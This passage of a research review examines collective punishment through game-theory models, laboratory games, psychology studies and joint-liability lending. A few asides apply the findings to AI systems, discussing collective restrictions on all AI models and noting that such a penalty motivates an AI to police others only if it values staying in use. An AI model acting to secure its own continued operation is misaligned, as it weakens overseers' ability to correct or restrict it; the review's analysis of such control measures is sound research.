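Confronting the offender is worth 500 to either group, but in the large group almost all of the benefit goes to other people, so he leaves the offender alone.

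This result depends on the assumption that members share a fixed fine. Oliver warns that a model produces a group-size effect only if the theorist builds one in, often by dividing something by the number of members. Dillbary and Miceli (2023), in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, similarly distinguish civil damages, which are diluted as more people share them, from criminal penalties, which each person suffers in full. A ticket ban is like a criminal penalty in this respect, because a fan misses the match however many others do.

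If every member loses 200 regardless of the group's size, confronting the offender is worth 100 to each member of either group, provided nobody else does it. Each may then wait for someone else to act. Suppose one confrontation is enough and all members are equally likely to attempt it. In equilibrium, the probability that a given member acts is about 38% in the group of five and only about 0.4% in the group of 500. Yet the chance that nobody acts rises only from about 9% to 15%, because the larger group has so many more people who might. Free-riding is therefore a much smaller problem when each member suffers the full penalty, at least if everyone knows about the planned offence.

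Heckathorn concluded that very small groups police themselves best. Oliver reworked his equations and found that the best group size increases as the risk of detection falls, especially below 10%. She also reports evidence that people free-ride less deliberately than such models assume. In a series of experiments, free-riding averaged about 50% and was higher when participants thought they were in larger groups. But when researchers asked people with an opinion on restarting the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor why they had not joined a campaign group, few said they were leaving the work to others. Most criticised the groups, lacked time or had never been asked.

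The inequality also implies that a collective penalty gives an AI system a reason to police others only if the system values staying in use. If it doesn't, it loses nothing it values when all AI systems are restricted, so the left-hand side is zero. It might still report misconduct because its developers trained it to, but the penalty would not be the reason.

### When the penalty will come anyway

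A collective penalty can become less effective in large groups for the same reason as fear of a spiral, which is that someone will probably trigger it anyway. If each member has a 1% chance of committing an offence, and a single offence triggers the penalty for everyone, the chance of punishment is about 5% for a group of five and more than 99% for a group of 500. Ensuring that one member doesn't offend then reduces the risk by about one percentage point in the small group and by less than a hundredth of a point in the large one.

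The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas makes the related argument in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that violence gives people no reason to obey if it falls on the innocent and the guilty alike. If a villager has a 20% chance of dying in an army reprisal whether or not he feeds the rebels, he gains no safety by refusing. He may be safer joining them if they can protect him. If the army kills only people who helped the rebels, obedience protects him.

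The argument holds completely only if the villager's conduct makes no difference to his risk. His conduct does affect his risk if the army shells a village only after an ambush and the villagers have some influence over the fighters. Many real cases fall between these two, and the wartime evidence is mixed.

The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found a parallel problem in *Group Lending, Repayment Incentives and Social Collateral* (1995). Suppose two borrowers each owe a bank 100, and the bank will impose a penalty worth 150 on each unless it gets back the full 200. If one borrower had taken out her loan alone, she would repay it, because 100 is less than 150. But if her partner's business fails and he cannot pay, she has to pay 200 to avoid a penalty of 150, so she does better to keep her money. The bank then loses the 100 she would have repaid on an individual loan.

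Joint liability can also help the bank. If the penalty were worth 250 to her, she would repay both loans. Besley and Coate also show that pressure from other members can make group lending more effective, because a borrower who defaults then has to fear her neighbours' anger as well as the bank's penalty. But their argument also implies that collective punishment can lead some people to break rules they would have obeyed under individual punishment. A fan who would have left his flares at home may light one if he is sure that others will get everyone banned anyway.

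### What members know and whether they will tell

In the models so far, members know who the offender is. The case for collective punishment often rests on this advantage over outsiders. In *Collective Sanctions* (2003), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argues that authorities can have good reason to punish a group even if its other members are not to blame. Like Nakao and Chai, he reasons that members can often identify and control offenders more easily than an outsider can.

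Dillbary and Miceli trace this line of thought to the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who argued that collective liability suited societies with so little privacy that everyone knew what everyone else was doing. The threat of being held liable for a neighbour's crime turned the whole population into informers. They also discuss a formal model by Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci in which this incentive weakens as a tribe grows larger and richer, partly because its members free-ride. Dillbary and Miceli complain that most of this literature dwells on the benefits of collective liability and neglects its costs.

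In *The Case Against Collective Liability*, Dillbary (2021) focuses on those drawbacks, arguing that shared liability can weaken people's incentives to monitor each other and take precautions, and can lead those who know the culprit to keep quiet, lie, or conspire with others to lie. Suppose a surgical team of five owes a patient 500 for a sponge that one of them left inside her. If the culprit confesses, he owes the whole 500. If nobody talks, each of the five owes 100. The culprit could give each of his four colleagues 100 to cover their shares and be no worse off than if he had confessed. If a finding of fault would also cost him his job, he would be willing to pay them more. Levinson is right that his colleagues can easily identify him, but they can also use what they know to demand payment for staying quiet.

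This problem arose in *Ybarra v. Spangard*, a famous American case that Miceli (2013) recounts in *Collective Responsibility*. A patient was injured during an operation but could not prove who had done it. The court let him recover damages jointly from several medical staff, reasoning that he lacked proof only because they would not testify against each other. The legal scholar Saul Levmore suggested a harsher rule. If the harm was 500, the court could threaten every member of the team with damages of 600 unless it learned who was responsible. The culprit would then save 100 by confessing, and he could no longer afford to buy his colleagues' silence, because silence would cost the team 3,000 in total.

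Levmore acknowledged that his proposal could fail. If the culprit expects that society would never tolerate such large penalties on innocent people, he will keep quiet and wait for the court to back down. The same problem applies to any collective threat that is frightening enough to make people talk but too unjust to carry out.

Even when members talk, they may not tell the truth. Miceli and Segerson (2004), in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*, point out that a group under threat has a reason to hand somebody over, whether or not that person is the offender. Unless the authority demands evidence, it may do no better than picking a member at random.

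One model compares collective and individual punishment when one offender is hiding among innocent people. If the authority cannot tell who did it, the two deter equally well. With ten suspects, it can fine each of them 100, or choose one at random and fine him 1,000. The offender expects to lose 100 either way, and the nine innocent people expect to lose 900 between them. If investigators can raise the chance of choosing the offender from one in ten to one in two, a fine of 200 deters him just as well, and the innocent people expect to lose only 100 between them. Individual punishment is therefore better if the investigation is worth its cost.

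Group punishment is the better choice only if the authority wants the offender to receive a penalty that fits his offense and detection is poor. Its advantage is then that a fine on all ten suspects is sure to reach the offender. Miceli and Segerson think these conditions describe ancient societies, which wanted revenge and had no police. Dillbary and Miceli add that group punishment might still be attractive for deterrence when suspects can't afford large fines. If none of the ten could afford a fine of 1,000, the authority could not achieve the same deterrence by fining one of them at random, but it could still fine all ten 100.

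None of these comparisons includes in-group policing as a benefit of collective punishment. Miceli and Segerson add a simple version by assuming that the group can hand over the offender with proof of his guilt, and is more likely to do so as the fine increases. This makes group punishment more attractive, although a sufficiently accurate investigation is still better. But the assumption leaves out the solidarity response, in which a harsher fine makes the group less willing to cooperate. Miceli and Segerson also say they cannot tell how a group's size would affect its willingness to give up an offender, because small groups may be more reluctant to betray a member, but offenders may stay anonymous more easily in large groups.

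### Offenders who want a reprisal

These models assume that the offender does not seek collective punishment, but some offenders hope for it. In *The Propaganda of the Deed* (2007), the political scientists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Eric Dickson model an extremist faction that competes with a more moderate one for a population's support. The extremists attack the government, hoping it will retaliate against the population and drive people to support them.

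A reprisal can help the attackers in two ways. It damages the economy, so people have less to lose by supporting a violent struggle. It also affects whether people think the government cares about their welfare. They are unsure at first, but if it strikes everyone when it could have pursued only the attackers, they are likely to conclude that it doesn't. Seeking a settlement, as the moderates do, then looks less promising. Restraint can improve the government's reputation for the same reason, so the provocation may fail.

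In Heckathorn's model, a stronger penalty makes compliance more stable because members have more to lose. In the provocation model, a harsher reprisal can have the opposite effect by bringing the extremists more supporters, so that anyone who tries to restrain them risks retaliation from a larger and angrier faction. The models differ because Heckathorn's members already know what the authority is like and care only about the costs and benefits of obeying it, while in the provocation model members learn about the authority from the punishment itself.

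Oliver discusses a model of protest in which the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp tried to include a similar effect. Opp had found that repression increased activism in the German peace movement overall. It added to the disadvantages of protesting, but it also radicalised people, and the second effect was larger. His model reproduces this pattern, but Oliver judges it fatally flawed. The disadvantages can range 15 times as widely as the benefits, so protest would rarely be worthwhile, and Opp gets around this by stipulating that some people will protest even when the disadvantages outweigh the benefits. He chose the other values because they gave plausible results for this one movement. The model therefore adds little support for the finding about German activists, though the finding may well be right.

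Other researchers have also modelled the punisher's reactions. Hoover and Kowalewski argue from 101 empirical studies that governments and protest movements continually respond to each other, so looking at repression and dissent at a single moment can mislead. In their simulations, conflict was highest when both sides reacted strongly to each other, and lower when they were hard to provoke. Oliver, who reviews their work, considers many of their numbers arbitrary, and Hoover and Kowalewski did not test whether other values would change the result.

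## Laboratory games in which a group pays for one member

In a laboratory, researchers can impose a collective penalty on some groups, spare others, and record what every member does. Many of these experiments use a public goods game, in which people decide how much of their own money to put into a shared project.

Suppose three people each receive 20 tokens. For every token that one of them puts into the project, each of the three gets half a token back, so the group gains half a token overall but the contributor loses half a token. If all three contribute everything, each ends up with 30 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If two contribute everything and the third contributes nothing, the third ends up with 40 and the other two with 20 each. Each person therefore earns more by free-riding, whatever the others do, although all three earn more if everyone contributes than if nobody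 does.

### Collective fines against individual fines

Chapkovski (2021), in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, used these numbers with 108 students at Columbia University, who played 15 rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of three. In each round, a computer had a one-in-three chance of checking the group's contributions. If it found that a member had put in 10 tokens or fewer, that member lost 7 tokens under the individual rule, and all three members lost 7 each under the collective rule. In half the conditions, members could also punish each other at the end of the round, paying 1 token for every 2 they took away. The table gives the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

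| | Individual fines | Collective fines |
|---|---|---|
| Members cannot punish each other | 8.20 | 8.06 |
| Members can punish each other | 11.35 | 10.03 |

In the bottom row, where members could punish each other, they contributed less under collective fines than under individual ones. Collective fines should have done best there if they had led to effective policing within the group. Chapkovski's test found the difference statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the test appears to treat the row's 855 decisions as independent. They came from 57 people in 19 groups who were reacting to each other. In a regression that allows for repeated choices by the same person, the overall effect of collective fines is about −0.7 tokens, which could easily be chance. The experiment gives no sign that collective fines helped and only slight evidence that they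 did harm.

Among students who could punish each other, men contributed more under collective fines than under individual ones (14.7 tokens versus 10.0), while women contributed less (8.1 versus 12.0). Chapkovski did not set out to study gender, and judging by the averages, only eight men played under collective fines with peer punishment, so the pattern may well be due to chance.

The fines were also small. Someone who put in 11 tokens to be safe gave up 5.5, while the expected fine for putting in nothing was a third of 7, or about 2.3, so a purely selfish player would have ignored it. The collective rule gave members little extra reason to police each other. When a free-rider starts contributing 11 tokens, each of the others gains 5.5 under either rule. Under the collective rule they also avoid an expected loss of 2.3, but only if nobody else is offending. With collective fines and peer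 punishment, 36% of contributions were too low. If offences were independent, a member who complied would still have had a 59% chance that at least one partner had not, and so would often have been exposed to a fine anyway.

In a survey after the game, most participants called the collective rule unfair, and those who thought their rule fairer contributed more. Chapkovski thinks this perceived unfairness is why collective fines did not work better. But what happened in the game could also have shaped opinions of the rule, since a student whose partners kept getting the group fined had reason both to contribute less and to resent the rule.

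### Whether members punished each other more

Chapkovski expected members to punish each other more often under collective fines, but the article compares only contributions, not the amount of punishment. *Collective sanctions* (Chapkovskii, 2018), a doctoral thesis by the same researcher, whose name is spelled differently there, tests this more directly. Participants could take money from a charity. After making their own choice, they saw what the others had done and could punish them. The threat of a collective penalty significantly increased how often participants punished each other, but it did not reduce the thefts.

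This is the clearest laboratory evidence that collective punishment can make group members police each other, but it is also evidence that such policing may achieve nothing. One possible reason is that members could act only after the theft, so their punishment could deter only thieves who expected it. Outside the laboratory, members can sometimes act earlier, as when fans at a turnstile take away a flare before anyone lights it.

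Rauhut and Chapkovski (2017) also designed an experiment based on the Fearon-Laitin model, in which members of two groups could punish the other group collectively. They predicted that people would then punish their own uncooperative members more, and with less favouritism. Chapkovskii reports an experiment of this kind in which neither in-group punishment nor cooperation between the groups increased. But participants mostly avoided punishing the other group collectively, so its members may have had little reason to fear such punishment.

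### When the enforcer wants something else

The political scientist Eric Dickson ran an earlier experiment in 2007 but did not publish it in a journal. As Chapkovski describes it, one of five players became the authority and could punish the other four collectively. In some groups the authority's interests matched the other players' because it earned more when they contributed more, while in other groups it earned more when they contributed less. Collective punishment slightly increased cooperation where interests matched, but the effect soon faded.

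Accounts differ on what happened when interests were opposed. Chapkovski describes a strictly negative effect on cooperation. *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task*, a later article, reports instead that the punished members contributed more to the project that the authority wanted to suppress. If the second account is right, their behavior was close to a solidarity response.

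Dickson's game made it hard for in-group policing to succeed. Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Collective Incentives and Cooperation in Teams with Imperfect Monitoring*, point out that punishing a fellow member cost about three times as much as in most such games, and that even the maximum punishment left free-riding profitable. They also object that Dickson had no groups without collective punishment, which makes it hard to tell how much difference collective punishment made.

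### Penalties that members choose in advance

Collective penalties did much better when members could commit themselves to them before playing. In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023), Duell, Mengel and colleagues put people into groups of four for 50 rounds. (Mengel and colleagues had reported the same experiment in 2018, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.) In each round, members contributed either all 20 of their tokens or none. Everyone learned the exact total, but the information about who had contributed was wrong 40% of the time.

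In one version, members decided after the contributions whether to take 20 tokens from everybody, themselves included. In another, they decided beforehand whether everybody would automatically lose 20 tokens if even one member failed to contribute. In both versions the computer picked one member at random and carried out that member's choice. In the advance version, everyone knew whether the penalty was in force before deciding what to contribute. Other groups could punish individuals, either afterwards or by committing to it in advance. The table gives the share of members who contributed in the last ten rounds.

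| | Punishment decided afterwards | Members can commit beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on individuals | 29% | 50% |
| Penalty on everyone | 30% | 62–66% |

The last cell is a range because two of the paper's regressions give different figures. Without any punishment, 34% contributed. Committing in advance clearly mattered. It is less certain that penalizing everyone also mattered, because the gap between the two figures on the right could be partly chance. But individual penalties were wasteful because members so often punished the wrong person.

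The automatic penalty changed which choice earned a member more. If the other three contributed, he earned 40 tokens in the round by contributing and 30 by keeping his tokens, because the penalty took 20 of the 50 he would otherwise have earned. If anyone else held back, the penalty applied whatever he did, and he earned 10 tokens more by holding back too. Groups could therefore settle on everyone contributing or nobody contributing. With the penalty in force, 94% contributed in the final round.

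Groups that want such a penalty may be more cooperative to begin with. But because of the random draw, some groups got the penalty and others with equally many supporters did not, so the two can be compared. When two of the four members had favoured the penalty, 76% contributed with it and 43% without. With three supporters, the figures were 92% and 56%. With only one, they were 55% and 44%, a difference that could easily be chance, and members earned slightly less on average with the penalty.

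The groups with one supporter come closest to collective punishment by an outsider, since three of the four members had the penalty forced on them. Duell and colleagues describe these groups as relatively uncooperative, so it is hard to say whether they did badly because most members had not agreed to the penalty. The researchers also did not test an automatic penalty that an outside authority announces without asking anyone. Mengel and colleagues describe an older experiment that came closer, in which Nalbantian and Schotter (1997) paid workers a higher wage only if their group reached a target. Effort rose at first, but by the end it was no higher than without the penalty. This suggests that agreement matters, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

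Members who faced a penalty on the whole group did not police each other, because they could not punish an individual and had only a poor idea of who deserved it. They contributed because they would have lost tokens by holding back. Since they could choose the penalty themselves, the arrangement is closer to agreed joint liability than to a ticket ban.

### Cheating that nobody can trace

The 40% fall in cheating that Schild reports comes from a task called the Mind Game. Participants write down a number in private, see a random number on a screen, and earn money if they say that the two match. If 1,000 people play and the chance of a match is one in ten, about 100 should have a match. If 300 claim one, about 200 have lied, but nobody can tell which ones. A 40% fall would leave about 120 liars.

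*Testing the Effectiveness and Endorsement of Collective Punishment*, published by Schild and colleagues in the *European Journal of Personality*, covers six studies with 11,020 participants in three countries, but only four were cheating experiments. In the other two, researchers asked people in Denmark during the Covid-19 pandemic whether the whole country should face stricter rules if some citizens broke the existing ones.

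Nobody in the Mind Game could police the cheats, so cheating must have fallen because people decided for themselves not to lie. People who scored higher on the personality trait of emotionality reduced their cheating more, which Schild thinks may reflect concern for others or worry about bad outcomes. Copies of an AI model that work separately and cannot see each other's actions would be in a similar position. A threat to punish them all could deter any copy that cared about the penalty from misconduct, but it could not lead the copies to police each other.

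Zickfeld and colleagues compared group and individual penalties in an online tax game with more than 700 people in the UK, according to Aarhus University's *Punishing the whole group—not just the individual* (2026). Players could earn more by misreporting. Penalties on the whole group reduced cheating more than penalties on the cheat alone. The players could not talk to each other, and the researchers suspect that concern for the others explains the result.

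A collective penalty also tells people what the punisher considers unacceptable, and this message may account for much of its effect. In *The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment*, Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues (2026) compared the penalty with the message alone in a Mind Game with 1,556 online participants. Some played without a penalty. Others were told that everyone in their group would lose money if its cheating exceeded a certain level, though the loss was smaller than what a liar gained. A third set were told only that cheating should not exceed that level. The collective penalty reduced cheating, but stating the limit alone reduced it more.

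Xiao and colleagues suggest that the penalty leads people to calculate whether lying is profitable instead of asking whether it is right. They tested only a weak penalty, and a heavier one might have worked better than the statement. Still, when an experiment compares a collective penalty with saying nothing, the measured effect of the penalty includes the effect of the message that comes with it. Some of the 40% reduction could come from such a message.

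In one experiment, the threat of collective punishment made cheating worse. *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task* describes how 49 economics students at an Israeli college rolled a die in private and reported the result, for 10 shekels per dot. Honest reports should average about 3.5, but the students' reports averaged 4.18. The researchers told them that many had cheated, cancelled the payments and announced a second round. If the average exceeded 3.5 again, they would deduct the excess from everyone's pay, except from students who reported a 1. The average rose to 5.02, and the share of students reporting a six rose from 30% to 55%. In another class of 57, who got the same accusation but no threat, the average rose only from 4.21 to 4.35.

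The fine hardly deterred anyone. A student who added one dot to his report raised the average by 1/49 of a dot, so he gained 10 shekels and lost about 0.2. An honest student expected to pay for everyone else's lies and could make up the loss by lying too. The researchers also suggest that students may have thought that if they were going to be treated as cheats, they might as well enjoy the benefits. That would be defiance, but self-protection explains the results equally well. The experiment compared only two classes, five months apart, so a few talkative students could have produced the difference. Still, these students were classmates, so the result counts against the hope that people will hold back simply because they know those who will pay.

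### Punishment between members, with and without talk

Even if a collective penalty did get members to punish each other, the group might end up worse off, because punishment leaves both the punisher and the punished with less. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026) measured this on a much larger scale in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*. Their experiment had no outside authority or collective penalty, but it shows when punishment between members helps the group.

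Researchers ran public goods games with 7,100 people under 360 sets of conditions, varying 14 features such as the number of players (from 2 to 20) and the number of rounds (from 1 to 30). Each game had a matching game that differed only in whether members could pay to reduce each other's earnings. In the first wave of games, this option raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what people had, but it lowered what groups earned. On a scale from 0 (nobody contributes) to 1 (everybody contributes everything), average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second.

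Outcomes varied widely around these averages. In the second wave, peer punishment cut the score from 0.72 to 0.40 under one set of conditions and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 under another. The most important feature by far was whether members could talk in a chat window. Alsobay and colleagues measured each feature's importance by scrambling it in their data and seeing how much worse their predictions became. Scrambling communication increased the error by 60%, compared with 18% for the next most important feature. Longer games made punishment more useful only when members could talk. The price and severity of punishment barely mattered.

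The researchers suggest that talking lets members agree on what they expect of each other and on whom to punish, so they need to punish less often. They also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict the results of the second wave. None of them did better than the researchers' statistical model, and the academics did no better than the laypeople. This is a reason to doubt confident predictions that a group will police itself well.

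### Why collective penalties worked in some games and failed in others

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Schild compared collective penalties with no penalty, while Chapkovski compared them with individual fines and had no groups without fines. Chapkovski's finding that collective fines were no better than individual ones therefore does not show that they had no effect. When members could not punish each other, they contributed almost the same amount under both kinds of fine, which fits Schild's view that collective punishment can deter about as well as individual punishment.

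The size of the penalty explains more. The next table compares what an offender gained with what he lost from the penalty he triggered, assuming for the first three rows that nobody else offended.

| Game | Offender's gain | Offender's own loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapkovski | 5.5 tokens | 2.3 tokens on average | No better than individual fines |
| Duell and colleagues, penalty in force beforehand | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | More cooperation than without a penalty |
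| Duell and colleagues, decided afterwards | 10 tokens | 20 tokens, if the chosen member decides to punish | No better than without a penalty |
| Die-rolling task | 1 dot | 0.02 dots | More cheating than without the threat |

The penalty worked where it was certain and cost the offender more than he gained. Fatas, Morales and Ubeda (2010) found something similar in an experiment that Chapkovski describes. If a group contributed too little, one random member lost his share of the project. Participants thought this was unfair but cooperated significantly more. The chance of exclusion rose with the number of offenders, so each member had a reason to comply even if others did not. But people do not respond only to their own losses. Xiao's participants cheated less under a penalty too small to make lying unprofitable, and even less when they were told only what was expected of them.

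In the successful games, people had to change only their own behaviour. Where members could punish each other under a collective penalty, as in Chapkovski's game and the charity experiment, they did not increase cooperation or reduce thefts. But conditions in both games made it hard for members to police each other. Chapkovski's students could not talk to each other and did not know who their partners were, and participants in the charity experiment could respond to a theft only after it had happened.

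## Psychology experiments on threatened and blamed groups

Most players in these games were strangers grouped by a computer. But football fans and villagers belong to groups they care about, and a penalty on the whole group may change how attached they feel to it and whom they blame. Psychologists have studied such attachments for decades, but seldom in groups that an outsider punished for one member's offence.

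*Understanding collective punishment* (Çoksan, Üzümçeker and Esses, 2025) reviews 47 studies from 24 articles. Some examined what leads people to punish a whole group, and others examined how punishment affects members' attachment to their group, their cooperation with each other and their opinion of the punisher. *Are collective punishment policies doomed to backfire?* (Çoksan, 2025) describes the studies on consequences as limited in number. One of them, by Uysal and colleagues, found that members of punished groups considered the punisher less fair and trusted it less. Çoksan uses such findings and three political cases to argue that collective punishment tends to strengthen a group's unity. But members can distrust a punisher without becoming more united, and the three cases differ in many ways besides the punishment.

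The rest of the evidence is mostly indirect, because the main experiments measure attitudes, usually towards imaginary or staged offences, rather than whether anybody stops, reports or expels a real offender.

### Identifying with a rejected group

Under the rejection-identification model, the best-known theory on the solidarity side, people who feel rejected by a dominant group become more attached to their own. Branscombe, Schmitt and Harvey (1999), in *Perceiving Pervasive Discrimination Among African Americans*, tested it with a one-time questionnaire of 139 African Americans. Participants estimated how far racial prejudice would explain ten unpleasant events, such as a waiter serving them last, and said whether they had lost opportunities because of their race. In the researchers' statistical model, those who saw prejudice as widespread identified more with other African Americans and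 were more hostile to Whites. Stronger identification was also associated with higher self-esteem, which partly offset the harm of feeling rejected.

The simple correlations are less impressive (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Identification correlated at only 0.09 with blaming prejudice for the ten events, and at 0.26 with a sense of having lost opportunities. Hostility to Whites correlated at 0.43 with both. In this sample, feeling rejected was more closely related to anger at the other group than to attachment to one's own. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who identify strongly with a group may notice more prejudice against it.

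Experiments give better evidence of cause, and Branscombe and colleagues cite several. Jetten and colleagues changed how much discrimination people with body piercings expected, and those who expected more identified more with other pierced people. Turner and colleagues found that a failure that threatens a group's status can make it more cohesive. Newson (2017), in *United in Defeat*, a thesis on football fans, also draws on research suggesting that shared painful experiences can make people feel at one with their group, and that this feeling makes them more willing to fight and die for it.

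In another of the cited experiments, Ellemers found that people in low-status groups identified more with their group when they had no way to move up on their own. A ticket ban might therefore shrink a supporters' club instead of uniting it if fans can escape the ban by leaving.

Rejection does not always increase people's attachment to their group, either. *Neither Asian nor American* (Nguyen, Wellman and Beam, 2026) reports three studies of Asian Americans, with 113, 255 and 235 participants, conducted after some people had blamed Asians for Covid-19. Participants who had experienced more discrimination identified less as American but did not identify more as Asian in any of the studies. In the second study, American identification fell only among participants who had just read an article about discrimination against Asians. For each additional point of discrimination they reported on a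 seven-point scale, their American identification was about half a point lower. Members of a punished group could likewise lose their loyalty to the wider community without growing closer to each other.

Prejudice also differs from collective punishment in that it need not involve an offender whom group members could blame. Members of a punished group may also think the penalty is partly deserved. Branscombe and colleagues expect their model to apply mainly when people consider their treatment illegitimate. They cite an experiment in which a man rejected overweight women, who attributed this to their weight and felt worse than women of average weight. The researchers' explanation was that the women saw rejection for their weight as legitimate, so blaming it on prejudice did not protect them.

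The number of people who discriminate also seems to matter. Abelson and colleagues found that people responded as individuals when isolated people discriminated against them, and more as a group when several members of the other group did. One harsh referee is therefore less likely to unite a team than a whole league that treats it badly.

According to the model, people show solidarity because they want to belong and to think well of themselves. AI systems would respond this way only if they had similar motives or had learned to imitate people.

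### Revenge on people who did nothing

Solidarity can include revenge on the group's behalf as well as attachment to it. The psychologist Brian Lickel and colleagues used the term "vicarious retribution" for revenge in which neither the avenger nor the target had any part in the original attack. For example, a villager whose own family escaped a bombardment might shoot a soldier who had never fired on the village. Collective punishment can itself be vicarious retribution, and it can provoke more of it.

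Çoksan cites research in which people were more likely to punish another group when membership of their own was central to their identity. If a collective penalty strengthens that identity, it could make members more willing to retaliate. *Collective Punishment and Intergroup Relations*, the summary of a project funded by the German research foundation (DFG) since 2025, describes plans to test this. The researchers expect collective punishment to increase identification, hostility and a sense of victimhood, and thereby make people more willing to join confrontational action against the punisher. They also plan to compare punishing the whole group with punishing only its leaders. The planned outcomes concern action against the punisher, not the offender, so the project may not show whether collective punishment makes members restrain each other.

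People may decide to take revenge before they decide who is responsible. *Collective punishment depends on collective responsibility and political organization* (Pereira, Berent and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which participants who punished an uninvolved person more also held that person more morally responsible, but only if the researchers asked about responsibility after the punishment. This suggests that they were justifying a choice they had already made. If so, convincing a punished group that most soldiers had nothing to do with the shelling might do little to protect those soldiers.

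Laboratory studies may overstate how readily punished groups retaliate, though. *Why we sometimes punish the innocent* (Pereira and van Prooijen, 2018) cites earlier research which found that people punish groups more when the groups look united, but only if those groups cannot retaliate. An army or a government can usually retaliate.

### Judging one's own offenders

The main finding on how group members police each other is the black sheep effect, which Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens reported in 1988. People judge a deviant member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who does the same thing. The usual explanation is that a member's bad behaviour damages the group's image, so the others condemn or exclude the deviant to protect it. Collective punishment should strengthen this motive, because the offender then exposes the others to punishment as well as damaging their reputation.

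The evidence for the effect is weak, although introductory textbooks present it as a robust finding. Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023), in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, point out that many of the earlier experiments were very small. Two had 66 and 37 participants divided among four conditions, and two others had 46 and 28 divided between two conditions. Small experiments tend to exaggerate effects, because only a large difference will stand out from chance and researchers are more likely to publish differences that do.

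Bonetto and colleagues ran six larger studies in France and the United States, with 1,132 participants. In the American studies, people read a fictitious report that either American or foreign basketball fans had started a brawl at the 2016 Olympics. They then said how much they blamed those fans and chose a fine of up to $1,000. French participants judged someone with homophobic or dogmatic views who was either similar to them or different in age or nationality. Across the six studies, participants judged members of their own group about as harshly as outsiders (d = −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.06). The statistic d measures a difference in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small.

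These studies did not copy the original procedures, and their participants had little at stake. A dogmatic 21-year-old poses little threat to the reputation of French students, and none of the American participants stood to lose anything because of the brawl. A black sheep effect could still appear when a whole group faces a penalty, but the general effect was too poorly supported to assume that it will.

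Members sometimes excuse a deviant instead. Pereira and colleagues report that people are more lenient towards a fellow member when his guilt is uncertain, because they can then play down the offence, and harsher when he is clearly responsible. This is a problem for collective punishment, which authorities often use because they cannot prove who committed the offence. Unless members know more than the authorities do, they can give each other the benefit of the doubt.

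A group's response also depends on whether its members regard the act as wrong. Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection*, note that people often punish outsiders more harshly than members of their own group, but often punish insiders more when the offence departs from the group's own norms. An attack on an occupying army may break no norm of the attacker's village. If the village has a norm of opposing the army, the informer is the deviant, and a black sheep effect would make his neighbours condemn him rather than the attacker.

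Even members who want to restrain an offender may not want to hand him over. *The Relational Nature of Punishment* reports five experiments, with 2,170 participants, on how people respond when someone close to them or someone more distant wrongs a third person. Participants wanted the authorities to punish those close to them less, but were more likely to confront them and punished them more themselves. The experiments tested personal closeness, not group membership, but many members of a village or a supporters' club are friends or relatives. They may discipline an offender at home while refusing to name him to the police, and an outside punisher would see only the refusal.

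A collective penalty can also change what people think of the offence. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, participants under a collective penalty considered lying less acceptable and expected others to lie less, although simply stating the limit changed people's views about as much. In the Danish surveys that Schild reports, people who followed the Covid-19 rules supported collective restrictions more. Some compliant members may therefore side with the punisher even though the penalty would affect them too. But these Danes were judging a proposal, and they might have felt differently after a few weeks of restrictions that others had caused.

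### Why people punish tightly knit groups

People are more willing to punish a whole group when it looks like a single unit whose members are alike and interchangeable, a quality psychologists call entitativity. Pereira and van Prooijen compared groups of strangers with groups of friends from the same sports team in three experiments. In the first, teenagers from a summer camp vandalised a village. In the second, Dutch students in a laboratory saw an actor raise his middle finger behind the experimenter's back. The third concerned a student who put plagiarised text into a group assignment. The table gives the average support for punishment on a scale from 1 to 7.

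| Offence | Participants | Punishing strangers | Punishing friends | Punishing only the offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism | 203 | 4.20 | 4.78 | 5.57 |
| Rude gesture | 62 | 1.71 | 2.46 | 2.52 |
| Plagiarism | 209 | 4.33 | 4.78 | not tested |

Pereira and van Prooijen report effect sizes of d = 0.16 to 0.18, but the usual formula, applied to their averages, gives about 0.4 for the first and third experiments and 0.6 for the second. The second experiment had few participants, and its result barely reached statistical significance. All three experiments measured stated support for punishment, and participants may have disliked sports teams in particular.

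Support for punishing a group can depend more on what the other members knew than on how close they are. In an experiment by Pereira and colleagues with 39 Swiss students, support for punishing a whole group over one member's plagiarism averaged 2.78 out of 7 when the others had been unaware of it and 4.33 when they had known and done nothing (d = 1.07). People seem to hold members responsible for failing to police each other, so a group has reason to make its policing visible if it wants to avoid punishment. Collective apologies may also help, since Çoksan cites evidence that they reduce support for punishing the group.

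Copies of one AI model are more alike than the members of any sports team. If these findings carry over, people will find it easy to support restricting every copy for what one did, whether or not the others knew about it or could have prevented it.

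## Joint liability in lending, schools and historical communities

Most laboratory games end within hours, and the groups then break up. Lenders, teachers and rulers have held people responsible for each other's conduct for months, years and sometimes centuries, which gives members time to find out who is unreliable and act on it.

### Borrowers who guarantee each other's loans

Lenders who serve poor people often cannot ask for collateral such as land. Many have instead relied on joint liability, in which members of a group guarantee each other's loans. In theory, this gives each borrower good reason to keep unreliable people out, watch what the others do with their money, and press them to repay. Giné and Karlan (2014), in *Group versus individual liability*, tested this by removing the guarantee.

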